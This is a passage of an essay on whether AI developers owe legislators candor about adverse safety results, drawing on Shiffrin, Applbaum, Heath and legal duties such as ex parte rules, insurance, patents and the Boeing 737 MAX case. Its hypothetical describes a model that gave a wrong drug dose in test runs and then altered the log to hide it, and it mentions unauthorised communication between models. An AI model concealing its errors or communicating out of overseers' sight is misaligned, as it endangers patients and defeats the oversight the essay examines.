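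Lobbying does not fit well as a suspended context, where listeners do not presume that speakers are truthful. Suspending that presumption needs a justification, and a committee holds a hearing because it wants information for writing a law. If senators presumed nothing about the truthfulness of witnesses, they would have little reason to hold one. Shiffrin is particularly strict about public institutions. She objects to much of the deception in psychology experiments, for example, because universities are supposed to stand for reliable ways of sharing knowledge. A legislature that gathers evidence in public is similarly entitled to truthfulness from the people who speak to it.

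*Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019) questions whether suspended contexts are the right framework for institutions, and argues that police insincerity does not necessarily undermine police work as a way of gathering knowledge. An undercover officer, for example, may have to lie to learn the truth. But that lie helps the police find something out, whereas a witness who misleads a committee leaves it less informed.

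Some statements invite officials to rely on them more than others do. Premise 3 applies only weakly to most of OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047, which was mainly opinion. Anthropic invited more reliance by reporting its own experience with a safety policy. The argument therefore places a stricter duty on a company that offers evidence than on one that offers only opinions, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that opinions are safer. Officials can remove much of this difference by putting direct questions to companies that offer only opinions.

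### Leaving things out

Suppose a flea market seller has priced a valuable painting at $20. Many people think a knowledgeable buyer may pay that and say nothing. But suppose the buyer had first offered to value the seller's pictures, and valued that one at $20 without mentioning the famous signature on the back. Very few people would defend this, even if the buyer had carefully said that the $20 was for the frame, and the frame was worth exactly that. The buyer knew the same things in both cases, but the offer of a valuation gave the seller a reason to stop looking for other advice.

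Premise 4 applies the same idea to officials. When Northmere tells the senator that its model refused 200 requests, it offers its word as a reason to stop worrying. If the figure turned out to be incomplete, the senator would have much more ground for complaint than a stranger who had overheard it.

A defender of ordinary lobbying could point out, as the court did in Safavian's case, that lawyers routinely advise clients to answer truthfully and volunteer nothing. This is good advice for someone who might go to prison, and it would be harsh to call them dishonest for following it. A company trying to shape a law that will bind millions of other people is much less vulnerable. Its excuse for volunteering nothing is more plausible when an agency is investigating it for an offence, and individual employees may also need lawyers then.

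Shiffrin's book supports premise 4 only indirectly, since it is mainly about assertions the speaker does not believe, and a half-truth contains no such assertions. Her later paper, *Learning About Deception From Lawyers* (Shiffrin 2019), comes closer to supporting it directly. She points out that the law often deals with people who deceive through carelessness, and argues that philosophers should pay attention to them too. She thinks careless deception may sometimes be wrong even where deliberate deception about the same thing would be permissible. To explain why, she says, we would have to ask when a relationship makes one person responsible for what another comes to believe.

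Her point exposes a gap in premise 4. Suppose Northmere's policy staff write to the senator about six clean tests because they have seen no other results and never thought to ask the testing team for the rest. Nobody exploited anything, but the senator is as badly misled as before. An expert who invites reliance should therefore also take reasonable care, which here would have meant sending the testing team one email.

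Simpson objects that Shiffrin overstates how much depends on sincerity. He says she writes as if insincerity threatened to destroy the relations that hold a community together, whereas most people stay on good terms despite many lapses. He suggests that the reasons for sincerity are real but that an emergency can override them. The argument for candor works better with Simpson's more modest view, which does not assume that one misleading letter will ruin Congress and which allows exceptions. A developer may, for instance, leave out a working method of attack or a victim's name.

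### Two gaps before the conclusion

Premise 4 forbids a company to exploit reliance, but the conclusion requires it to disclose adverse facts. Northmere could apparently satisfy the premise by not trying to influence officials at all. The argument therefore supports a conditional duty, under which a company that tries to influence a decision must include the material facts on both sides. A developer that did not lobby might still have other duties, such as warning people in danger. Frontier developers lobby constantly, so few of them would avoid the conditional duty.

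A company also cannot avoid the duty by talking about a safer subject. Suppose Northmere opposes the bill on outside testing and talks only about what the bill would cost employers. Whether the bill is worth that cost depends on what outside testers would find, and Northmere already knows about 30 things they might find.

The other gap in the argument is why a developer would owe officials more candor than it owes the public, which bears the risk and cannot check the facts either. One reason is that officials turn what they believe into rules for everyone. Another is that a company can give a committee sensitive details in confidence that it could not safely publish.

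These reasons justify treating testimony differently from an advertisement, or a technical briefing differently from a chief executive's remarks on a podcast. They give much weaker support for treating testimony differently from the safety report a developer publishes with a new model. In that report, the developer invites readers, often including officials, to rely on its private knowledge in much the same way. The report should include the adverse facts too, except any that are dangerous to publish.

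### The company and the witness

Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. The team examined more than two million pictures of particle collisions to find the 47 events they wanted. According to one participant, no single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig thinks that either individuals can know things "vicariously", through colleagues they have reason to trust, or the knowledge really belongs to the group.

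At a large developer, one team runs a safety test, another decides what it means for the release, and a third writes the testimony. If only individuals owed candor, a company could avoid the duty by keeping its witnesses ignorant. The company itself must therefore owe the duty, which includes getting the relevant facts to the person who speaks for it. Witnesses also have a narrower duty of their own, because nobody else controls what they say when they testify.

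| What happened at Northmere | Did the company breach its duty? | Did the witness? |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive knew about the 30 successes and left them out | Yes | Yes |
| Staff kept the results out of the briefing papers, and the chief executive asked for all of them | Yes | No |
| The chief executive told staff not to mention any bad results before the hearing | Yes | Yes |
| The testing team finished an hour before the hearing and could not reach anyone | No, if it told the senator soon afterwards | No |

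The people who wrote OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack may have been honest, but the company could still have failed to take reasonable care if nobody told them what staff had noticed in May. Likewise, Anthropic could have been at fault over the false visa applications even if Amodei knew nothing about them. That would depend on how long its staff had known and whether they should have told him before he met President Trump.

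Blaming the company alone would also give witnesses less reason to ask difficult questions before testifying. Senior executives can usually get answers from their staff, so it is fair to expect more preparation from them than from an engineer the committee called to explain one experiment.

### Opinions inside the company

Candor requires witnesses to be sincere in the opinions they give, but not to give every opinion they hold. If Northmere's chief executive tells a senator that states should leave AI to Congress, the executive must believe it but has no duty to list the opposing arguments, which the senator can get from others.

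Disagreement among the company's own staff is a harder case. Suppose Northmere's head of security wrote a memo advising against the release because the model could help attack utilities. The memo contains an opinion, but it is a fact that the person best placed to judge gave that advice. If the chief executive tells the senator, "Our experts are comfortable with the risk," without mentioning the memo, the statement is a half-truth. If the chief executive says only, "I am comfortable with it," the memo is still material to a vote on outside testing, and the senator should hear that a senior specialist disagreed and why. The company need not name the memo's author. Nor need it report every doubt raised in casual conversation, which would overwhelm the senator with remarks that the speakers might not stand by.

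Such a rule could discourage staff from writing frank memos. This is a serious worry, because it is more important for companies to have internal criticism than for senators to read it. Limiting the duty to considered advice on the question before the official would reduce the harm, as would letting the company summarise the advice in its own words.

### Exaggerating the danger

The premises apply as much to a company that overstates a danger to get a rule it wants as to the more familiar case of a company that hides bad news to avoid regulation. Officials are just as dependent on the company, and the people an unnecessary rule would burden haven't agreed to it either.

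Suppose Northmere changes sides and supports the bill, because its rivals would find outside testing harder to afford. It now tells the senator that its model gave working help with an attack in 30 of 100 attempts. If 20 of those 30 answers repeated advice anyone can find in a textbook, Northmere should say so. Omitting this would be a half-truth, as omitting the 30 successes was when Northmere opposed the bill.

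Evidence conflicts on how often companies have this motive. Experts discussed using AI policy to hold back competitors in only three of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. One expert did not think developers were seeking such an advantage, since they had yet to sell their products successfully. Another thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost already kept small rivals out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to shield themselves from competitors.

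The first expert's reason is weaker now that the leading developers sell their models on a large scale. A company can also gain from a rule without shutting anyone out. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money catching up. Developers that support rules based on their own safety practices should therefore mention this benefit, even if they believe the rules are needed.

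The severity of a possible catastrophe is a good reason for officials to act on a small probability, but not a reason to tell them that the probability is large. Some people worried about AI would defend a little exaggeration because officials can repeal an excessive rule, while the damage from underestimating a catastrophe may be permanent. A witness can explain that difference without exaggerating, by saying, "I think this is unlikely, but it would be so bad that you should act now," and let the senators decide how much caution they want. Inflated warnings also reduce the trust that a developer may need when it finds something worse.

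A high estimate is not an exaggeration if the witness believes it and explains where it comes from. A witness who sincerely predicts disaster should say so when senators ask, even if they may find the prediction absurd.

### A witness asked only about benefits

Northmere's head of health products is testifying on a bill that would pay public hospitals to adopt AI. A senator asks, "How could your model help nurses?" The witness knows that it could save them hours of paperwork, and also that a colleague tested it on invented patient records last week. In 4 of 50 runs, the model entered the wrong dose of a drug and then altered the log to hide the mistake. Nobody has repeated the test, and Northmere has not published the results.

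An answer about paperwork would answer the question truthfully. But the senator is deciding whether to put the model in hospitals, and will probably take the answer to mean that Northmere knows of no special danger there. On the argument above, the witness should mention the result, even though the question did not cover it.

There are reasonable grounds for hesitating. The colleague may have set up the test badly, and a headline about hidden overdoses could turn hospitals against a system that would save lives. The witness may also be unable to explain the result properly. All of these are reasons to describe it carefully, and the witness could do that in a few seconds:

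> It could save nurses several hours a week. But last week we saw some worrying errors in a test on dosing records. We have not confirmed them, and we will send the committee what we have by Friday.

Suppose instead that the alarming result was the one about water utilities. The answer about nurses would then create no false belief about hospitals, and the witness could reasonably leave the result out of it. Northmere would still have a duty to disclose the result to the senator considering the bill on outside testing, without waiting to be asked.

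Northmere's lawyers might have told the witness not to mention the dosing errors. The company would then be in breach, and the witness would have to choose between disobeying an employer and misleading a senator. The witness could avoid both by saying, "I can't discuss the model's safety in hospitals today, and you should ask the company about it before you vote." This reveals nothing confidential, but it keeps the senator from taking silence as reassurance. The witness should not describe only the benefits.

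The timing of the vote affects how public the disclosure needs to be. If the committee will not vote for several weeks, Northmere could send the senators a confidential note that evening and give its researchers time to repeat the test. If the vote is that afternoon, the witness should disclose the result at the hearing, because the senators may have no other chance to hear about it.

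## Trades and proceedings that already impose candor

American and English law already requires some people and businesses to volunteer damaging facts. They include lawyers whose opponents are absent, businesses buying insurance, inventors applying for patents and companies that run nuclear reactors. The reasons for these duties help to show whether an AI developer talking to officials is in a similar position.

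### Lawyers with no opponent present

In an ordinary trial, a lawyer can usually leave the other side to find the facts that help it. A lawyer must disclose more in an ex parte proceeding, where the judge hears from only one side. For example, a woman who fears a violent husband may ask for an emergency protection order before he knows about the case. If her lawyer knows that he moved abroad last month, the lawyer must tell the judge.

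The duty of candor in ex parte proceedings, where only one side appears before the judge, comes from Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form. In the text published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer must disclose all material facts the lawyer knows that would help the judge decide, "whether or not the facts are adverse". *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that nobody else is there to bring out contrary facts, which leaves the judge "wholly dependent on the lawyer". The lawyer can still argue for the requested order.

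A separate rule, 3.9, covers lawyers who represent clients before legislatures and agencies that are making policy. They must reveal that they are acting for a client, must not knowingly make false statements, and must correct any earlier false statement of material fact. The official comment in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Advocate in nonadjudicative proceedings* explains that these bodies, like courts, should be able to "rely on the integrity of the submissions". But Rule 3.9 applies only paragraphs (a) to (c) of Rule 3.3, so it omits the duty to disclose adverse facts.

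The omission looks deliberate. Washington puts the same duty in paragraph (f) of its Rule 3.3, and Washington Courts' *RPC 3.9 Advocate in Nonadjudicative Proceedings* applies only paragraphs (a) to (e) of that rule to legislatures. The drafters may have assumed that people who disagree with a witness can address the legislature too. That works well for a hearing on a sales tax, because shopkeepers and economists know enough to contradict one another, but badly for test results that only Northmere has seen.

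Rule 3.9 also applies only to lawyers representing clients, so it would not bind Northmere's chief executive. The comments to the Model Rule limit it to official hearings and meetings at which the lawyer or client presents evidence or argument. It therefore probably does not cover a private briefing in the senator's office, even though that is the part of lobbying that most resembles an ex parte hearing.

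### Insurance and patents

People who buy insurance often know more about the risk than the insurer does. English law therefore imposed a duty of **utmost good faith**, which required buyers to volunteer every material fact they knew. If a buyer left one out, even innocently, the insurer could cancel the policy and refuse to pay.

The leading case, *Carter v Boehm* (1766), also set limits on the duty. The governor of a British fort in Sumatra had insured it against capture by a foreign enemy, and the French took it. The insurer refused to pay because the governor had not mentioned how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack. Lord Mansfield agreed that insurers depend on what buyers tell them, but he ruled for the governor. He reasoned that an insurer in London could judge the chance of a French attack at least as well as the governor could, and must have realised that a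 governor would not advertise his fort's weaknesses.

Britain has since relaxed the duty for consumers, who now only have to take reasonable care to answer the insurer's questions accurately. Businesses still have to volunteer material facts under the Insurance Act 2015. This difference makes sense because a household can't be expected to guess what matters to an insurer, while a company usually understands its own risks. An AI developer is more like the company, since Northmere knows much better than the senator which of its test results are alarming.

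An insurer that gets a vague answer can charge more or refuse to sell the policy, but if Northmere gives the senator a vague answer, it can still release its model unless a law stops it.

The USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* imposes a "duty of candor and good faith" on inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in a patent application. They must disclose everything they know that is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The rule is based on the public interest in patents. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the application, and the owner's rivals normally take no part in the examination.

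According to the USPTO's *Materiality Under 37 CFR 1.56(b)*, information is material if it would make part of the invention unpatentable unless the applicant can answer it, or if it contradicts a position the applicant is taking. The applicant need not send information that merely repeats what the examiner already has.

The healthcare company Abbott withheld the second kind of material information when it sought an American patent on a test strip for measuring blood sugar. It told the US patent office that a skilled reader of one of its earlier patents would think the strip needed a protective membrane. It had told the European Patent Office that the same wording made the membrane optional, but it did not show the American examiner those submissions. In 2012 a federal court held that Abbott could not enforce the patent. American law has no equivalent rule for an AI developer that tells one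 official its safety tests are rigorous and another that they are too immature to put into law.

### Nuclear reactors and broadcasters

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Completeness and accuracy of information*, whatever the companies it licenses tell the commission must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The companies must also report any information they have identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety or national security. They have two working days to do so, according to FindLaw's *Completeness and accuracy of information*.

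The obvious reason for these duties is danger to others, since people who live near a reactor cannot inspect it. The NRC was strict about omissions even before it adopted this rule. In the 1970s a Virginia power company failed to tell the NRC about evidence of a geological fault under a site where the company was building reactors. The NRC decided that an omission could count as a false statement even if the company had not meant to mislead, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1978. Under section 1001, by contrast, prosecutors must prove that the speaker knew the truth.

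A serious weakness of the duty to report hazards is that a company breaches it only if it has itself identified the information as significant. The two-day deadline may never start if nobody senior looks at a worrying result. OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised communication between models in May 2026 but did not escalate it, so OpenAI might not have broken a rule with the same wording if one had applied to AI developers. A rule for AI would also need to say who must assess such observations, and how soon.

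The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and regulates telephone companies, has a rule against half-truths. A company must not intentionally omit material information if the omission would make one of its factual statements misleading, according to CustomsMobile's *Truthful and accurate statements to the Commission*. The main justification is that licence holders know things about themselves that the commission does not. It cannot audit every station, so it relies heavily on what they report.

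The FCC first proposed a much broader rule, which would have covered any statement of fact made to it, and careless omissions as well as intentional ones. The final version, announced in the FCC's *Truthful Statements* (2003), applies to investigations, to decisions about particular parties and to a few other proceedings, such as those that assign television channels. It usually doesn't cover a telephone company's letter about a proposed general rule.

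Section 1001 and Rule 3.9 also demand more candor when an official is deciding a particular case than when officials are making rules for everyone. This spares members of the public who comment on a proposed rule without a lawyer from the stricter duty, but a mistaken rule can do far more damage than a mistaken decision about one television station.

### How dealings over AI compare

The table shows which of four features are present in each setting. Bold marks the feature that best justifies the existing duty. The last three rows concern a frontier developer discussing a safety bill, where no such duty applies.

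| Setting | No opponent present? | Private knowledge? | Benefit sought? | Danger to others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex parte court hearing | **Yes** | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Business insurance | No, the insurer looks after its own interests | **Yes** | Yes | Sometimes |
| Patent application | Usually | Sometimes | **Yes** | Rarely |
| Nuclear licence | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| FCC licence or investigation | Sometimes | **Yes** | Often | Rarely |
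| Hearing on an AI bill | Critics may attend, but without the test results | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Comment letter on an AI bill | Critics may reply if they see it | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Private briefing on an AI bill | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The case for a duty of candor is strongest for private briefings. As in an ex parte hearing, no opponent is present, and as in nuclear licensing, the developer has private knowledge of a dangerous technology.

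The comparison is weakest on what each party wants from the government. Inventors want patents and reactor operators want licences, which the government can refuse, so it can make candor a condition of granting them. Northmere usually wants a law that suits it, or no law, and it needs nobody's permission to ask. If the senator's bill created a licence for powerful models, the patent and nuclear rules would be good templates for the application form. They are less helpful for deciding what Northmere must say while the bill is under debate.

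### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added a system called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. Boeing later admitted to deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about this system, and the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* sets out the facts Boeing accepted.

One group at the FAA decided whether the Boeing 737 MAX was fit to fly, and another decided how much extra training its pilots would need. Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Requiring simulator training instead would have cost airlines far more and made the plane harder to sell.

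In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could switch on only during a sharp, high-speed turn that passenger flights would not normally make. Boeing then extended the system to nearly the whole speed range, including speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the group responsible for airworthiness about the change but not the training group, which provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016. An AI developer could make the same mistake by briefing a government testing centre and assuming that the Senate has the same information.

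On 15 November 2016 the chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)," and the colleague replied that "it wasn't a lie, no one told us that was the case". The colleague was right that the 2015 briefing had not been a lie, but both men now knew that the training group was relying on outdated information, and neither corrected it.

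A week later the chief technical pilot asked the group to delete MCAS from its report on training. "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope," he wrote. The group had agreed only because it believed the original description. He repeated the request in January. The report the FAA published in July 2017 did not mention MCAS, and neither did Boeing's manuals for American airlines.

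A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

Between the two crashes, Boeing said in a presentation to the training group that they had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. This was accurate but left out that the group had agreed without knowing about the change. The colleague from the 2016 chat had not revealed those messages, so Boeing passed on a half-truth from one of its own employees.

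In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, a crime that includes obstructing an agency's work by deceit. A Justice Department official, quoted by Michigan Public (2021), accused Boeing's employees of choosing "the path of profit over candor". The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain terms. Boeing also had to pay just over $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines, with $500 million going to the victims' families. Only $243.6 million of the total was a criminal penalty, equal to what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain would not deter a company that thinks it might not be caught, although the compensation made this deal much more expensive.

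Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX (Department of Justice, *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*). His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud in March 2022 (Koenig 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). Boeing's factual admissions do not bind him.

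The case against the company lasted much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing again admitted the crime. It promised to pay another $243.6 million in fines and $444.5 million for the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. In return, the department asked the court to dismiss the charge.

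O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He also called the Justice Department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since it had a signed confession. But earlier rulings did not let him refuse the dismissal just because he disagreed with the prosecutors. The appeals court rejected the crash victims' families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

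Boeing therefore admitted the crime twice without being convicted, even though prosecutors had unusually good evidence. They had a written record of the day the pilots learned the truth. They could also show that the training group depended on Boeing, because the pilots' team was responsible for giving it all relevant information. Northmere has no such role when it writes to a senator about a bill, so a similar case against it would be much harder to bring.

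### Telling officials too much

A duty of candor can also lead people to send officials too many documents. A patent applicant who hides one important document may lose the whole patent, but for many years sending an examiner hundreds of unimportant ones carried little risk. Cautious lawyers send repetitive material even though the rule does not require it.

In 2011, in the case over Abbott's test strips, the federal appeals court that handles patent cases complained that lawyers "regularly bury PTO examiners with a deluge" of references, most of them of marginal value. It also cited an estimate that 80% of patent infringement cases included an accusation that the owner had deceived the patent office. The court made such accusations harder to prove. A challenger must now show that the applicant meant to deceive the office and, in most cases, that the office would have refused the claim if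 it had known the truth. Abbott still lost the following year under this stricter test.

Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat studied more than a thousand patent cases in *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?* (2013). They found that when examiners rejected claims, they relied almost entirely on documents they had found themselves and rarely on references the applicants had submitted. Examiners may have ignored the applicants' references because there were too many to read. But applicants also tend to word their claims to avoid the earlier inventions they know about, so those references would seldom justify a rejection. The study is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure gives examiners little help than that applicants hide important references among many others.

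The USPTO has tried to reduce the number of references applicants submit. Its *Revision of the Duty To Disclose Information in Patent Applications* (2016) proposed aligning the office's definition of material information with the court's narrower test, but the office's manual still had the old definition in 2022. Since January 2025, the office has charged applicants an extra $200 if they submit more than 50 references, rising to $800 for more than 200 references.

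A badly written duty for AI developers could have the same result. Northmere might send the senator 4,000 pages of test records with the 30 successful attacks on page 2,911, and claim to have disclosed everything. Britain's Insurance Act guards against this by requiring businesses to disclose facts in a way that is "reasonably clear and accessible" to a prudent insurer. By that standard, Northmere would have to put the 30 successful attacks in its covering letter.

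## The case for letting developers argue one side

The senator weighing a bill on outside testing will hear from Northmere, but also from campaigners, rival developers and academics, most of whom argue for one side. A defender of ordinary lobbying would say that laws have always been made this way, and that Northmere can leave its opponents to make their own points.

### The defence

The First Amendment protects lobbying as a form of petition, and the people with the most at stake often know the most. Justice Black wrote for the Supreme Court in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961) that people hoping for a personal advantage probably "provide much of the information upon which governments must act". Officials would learn less if speaking became risky for these people.

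Advocates also look harder for good arguments than neutral witnesses do. In the debate over SB 1047, for example, Newsom could read letters from Anthropic and from former OpenAI employees that included some of what OpenAI left out.

Officials know that lobbyists are partisan and can discount what they hear. A duty of candor might even make officials too trusting. If they believed that companies told them everything, they might ask fewer questions, and a dishonest company would gain more from hiding a result than it does today.

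A candor duty would burden honest companies most. Northmere's policy staff would have to check with every testing team before a meeting, and its lawyers would worry about which results somebody might later call material, so the company might decide to say less. If it told the senator about the 30 disguised requests that worked, a rival could repeat the figure to Northmere's customers without disclosing its own test results.

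On this view, a duty to answer truthfully is enough, because officials who want a particular fact can ask for it, and a committee can issue a subpoena. When officials ask, the company also does not have to guess which fact matters.

### What Noerr-Pennington protects

American antitrust law is very tolerant of misleading lobbying. In the *Noerr* case, 24 railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign against the trucking companies that were taking their freight. The firm wrote material and made it look like the spontaneous views of independent citizens and civic groups. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies, and said the campaign had persuaded Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks.

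The trial judge ruled for the truckers without finding that any particular claim in the campaign was false. He found that the railroads' technique was to take "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distort it into falsehood "by emphasis and repetition", which is a good description of how selective emphasis turns into a half-truth.

The Supreme Court reversed. Black reasoned that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business rather than politics, and that using it against joint lobbying would raise serious questions about the right to petition. It did not matter that the railroads wanted to destroy their competitors. Both sides had used front groups to deceive officials. Black called the deception "reprehensible", but said it was of "no consequence so far as the Sherman Act is concerned".

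The **Noerr-Pennington doctrine** is also named after a second case, *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Under the doctrine, people who genuinely try to influence the government are generally immune from antitrust claims for doing so. They lose the immunity if their petition is a sham, as when a company files hopeless objections to a rival's permit just to delay it. *Noerr-Pennington* (2014), an article on the doctrine, cites appeals courts that have extended it beyond antitrust law.

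If Northmere misled the senator to get a licensing law that shut out smaller rivals, those rivals would probably have no antitrust claim against it. The doctrine would not protect Northmere from prosecution for perjury or, where section 1001 applies, for a false statement.

The doctrine is less settled when an agency is deciding a particular case. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Supreme Court in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) allowed an antitrust suit against companies accused of acting together to deny others free access to courts and agencies. The justices added that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" are not immune in court-like proceedings.

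Appeals courts have read that remark differently. In the Third Circuit's *In re Merck Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Litigation* (2024), doctors accused Merck, for decades the only American supplier of mumps vaccine, of hiding from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the vaccine lost potency before its expiry date. They also alleged that Merck used a flawed trial to keep its label claims, which a competitor then had to match to enter the market. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Declines to Revive Mumps Vaccine Antitrust Case Against Merck* (2025) reports that Merck has denied any wrongdoing.

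Because the case had not gone to trial, the judges had to read the evidence in the doctors' favour. They found that evidence "troubling" but held that Merck was immune because the company had really wanted the FDA's approval and had obtained it. They also noted that the FDA had taken no action against Merck over the vaccine. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in October 2025. The American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief supporting the doctors, says that every other federal appeals court to consider the question has rejected the Third Circuit's position.

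### Libel, lies and fraud

The right to petition does not protect every false statement in a letter to an official. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), David Smith, a candidate for United States Attorney, sued Robert McDonald for libel over two letters McDonald had written about him to President Reagan. McDonald claimed that the right to petition gave him absolute immunity, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that it did not, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McDonald v. Smith (1985)*. The justices treated petitions like other speech, so McDonald kept the ordinary protections of libel law, including the requirement that Smith prove malice. A rival could therefore sue Northmere for telling the senator a malicious lie about the rival's model, but the ruling does not help a senator whom Northmere has misled about its own model.

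In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Xavier Alvarez had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected the argument that the First Amendment leaves a statement unprotected merely because it is false, and two others found the law unconstitutional on narrower grounds. But the four treated the laws against perjury and false statements to federal officials as valid. The decision therefore limits the government's power to punish lies in general, but it does not create a right to lie to Congress.

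The four justices thought people could usually correct a lie by telling the truth. They suggested that a public database of medal winners would make lies like Alvarez's easy to expose, but no such database exists for Northmere's unpublished tests.

The tobacco companies invoked *Noerr-Pennington* when the government sued them for racketeering over their denials that smoking was addictive and harmful. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that the doctrine does not protect "deliberately false or misleading statements". It also held that a partly true statement can be fraud if meant to mislead, a much stricter standard than the literal-truth rule for perjury.

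A developer's lawyer could still find some comfort in the case, because the trial judge excluded six of the alleged acts, all testimony to Congress, as protected petitioning. The appeals court did not decide whether she was right, because the remaining acts, which aimed to deceive consumers, were enough to uphold the verdict. Federal mail and wire fraud also generally require a scheme to take money or property, and a senator's vote does not count as either. Northmere could therefore face a fraud claim for telling a utility that its tests were clean in order to sell it software, but probably not for telling a senator the same thing to defeat a bill.

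### What Applbaum and Heath allow

Courts may have good reasons to leave misleading lobbying unpunished, since officials could use the power to punish it against their critics, but that does not make the lobbying right. *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum, 2000) examines how lawyers, politicians and business people justify conduct that would be wrong outside their jobs, and argues that an act may be wrong to do even if it is "not wrong to allow".

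Applbaum also distinguishes expecting deception from consenting to it. Voters may expect a candidate to lie about an opponent, but they have not agreed to it. Likewise, a senator who expects Northmere to be partisan has not agreed to be misled, and the people who depend on the water utility have not agreed to anything.

Hired lobbyists have a further excuse in their loyalty to a client. Applbaum imagines a country called Badland, where everyone cheats for personal gain, and a neighbour called Roland, where everyone does the same things on someone else's behalf. One resident of Roland lobbies for a law that lets a client dump poison quickly, despite the risk to a third person's health, and believes it would be wrong to ask for anything less. The people of Roland are proud of their professional virtue, but the harm is the same as in Badland. Applbaum concludes that a promise to a client cannot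 make it right to wrong someone else. Northmere's lobbyists therefore need a better defence than that they are doing their job.

Defenders of one-sided argument could say that the contest as a whole serves the public, even though nobody in it tries to. Applbaum takes this argument seriously but wants them to explain how partisan acts add up to a good result, and to show that the conditions this requires exist. For lobbying, the explanation is presumably that each side exposes what the other leaves out, which works only if each side can find out what that is.

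A weaker version of the argument is that a company should not be the only one to present both sides. If campaigners tell the senator only about a model's failures, a developer that also mentions them may leave the senator with too negative a view of the model. But Northmere knows its own results better than the campaigners do, so it can correct that view without hiding anything, by reporting the successes and failures together.

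Heath (2007) points out in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that runners who train harder make life worse for their rivals, who must train harder too, and that we approve because spectators get a better race. Performance-enhancing drugs also force rivals to keep up, but they damage the athletes' health. Competition therefore excuses some selfish conduct, but only conduct that helps produce the benefit for which society permits the contest.

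Heath applies this to markets, where competition produces prices that reflect scarcity. Lobbying produces no prices, so if it benefits the public, it does so by leaving officials better informed. Finding a better argument against the bill is then like training, because the senator learns from it. Hiding the 30 successes is more like doping, because it improves Northmere's chances while making the contest less useful to everyone else.

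One of Heath's rules for business is not to exploit information asymmetries, where one party knows something important that the other does not. His example is the Hungarian paprika producers who brightened their spice with ground-up paint in 1994 and poisoned their customers with lead. Some producers started doing this to gain an advantage, and others followed to keep up.

Another of his rules is that companies should not oppose new regulations meant to correct a market failure, and he criticises carmakers for lobbying against compulsory seat belts. By this rule, if outside testing would correct a market failure, Northmere should not fight the bill, even with complete candor. The rule is too strict for many disputes about AI, because people disagree about whether a particular bill would correct a failure or create a new one. Developers may be the first to notice that a required test doesn't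 work, and officials need to hear that from them.

### Testing the defence

One-sided advocacy is more likely to leave an official well informed when an opponent knows enough to reply, someone can check the claim before the decision, and the official knows that the speaker is an advocate.

| Statement | Informed opponent? | Can someone check it? | Known advocate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published letter on what a bill requires | Yes, including the bill's author | Yes, against the text | Yes |
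| Published forecast that developers will leave a state | Yes, but not about the company's own plans | Only in part | Yes |
| Testimony about unpublished tests | Sometimes, but without the results | Not usually | Usually |
| Advertisement from a proxy group | Often | Depends on the claim | Only if viewers know who paid |
| Private briefing on unpublished tests | No | No | Not always |

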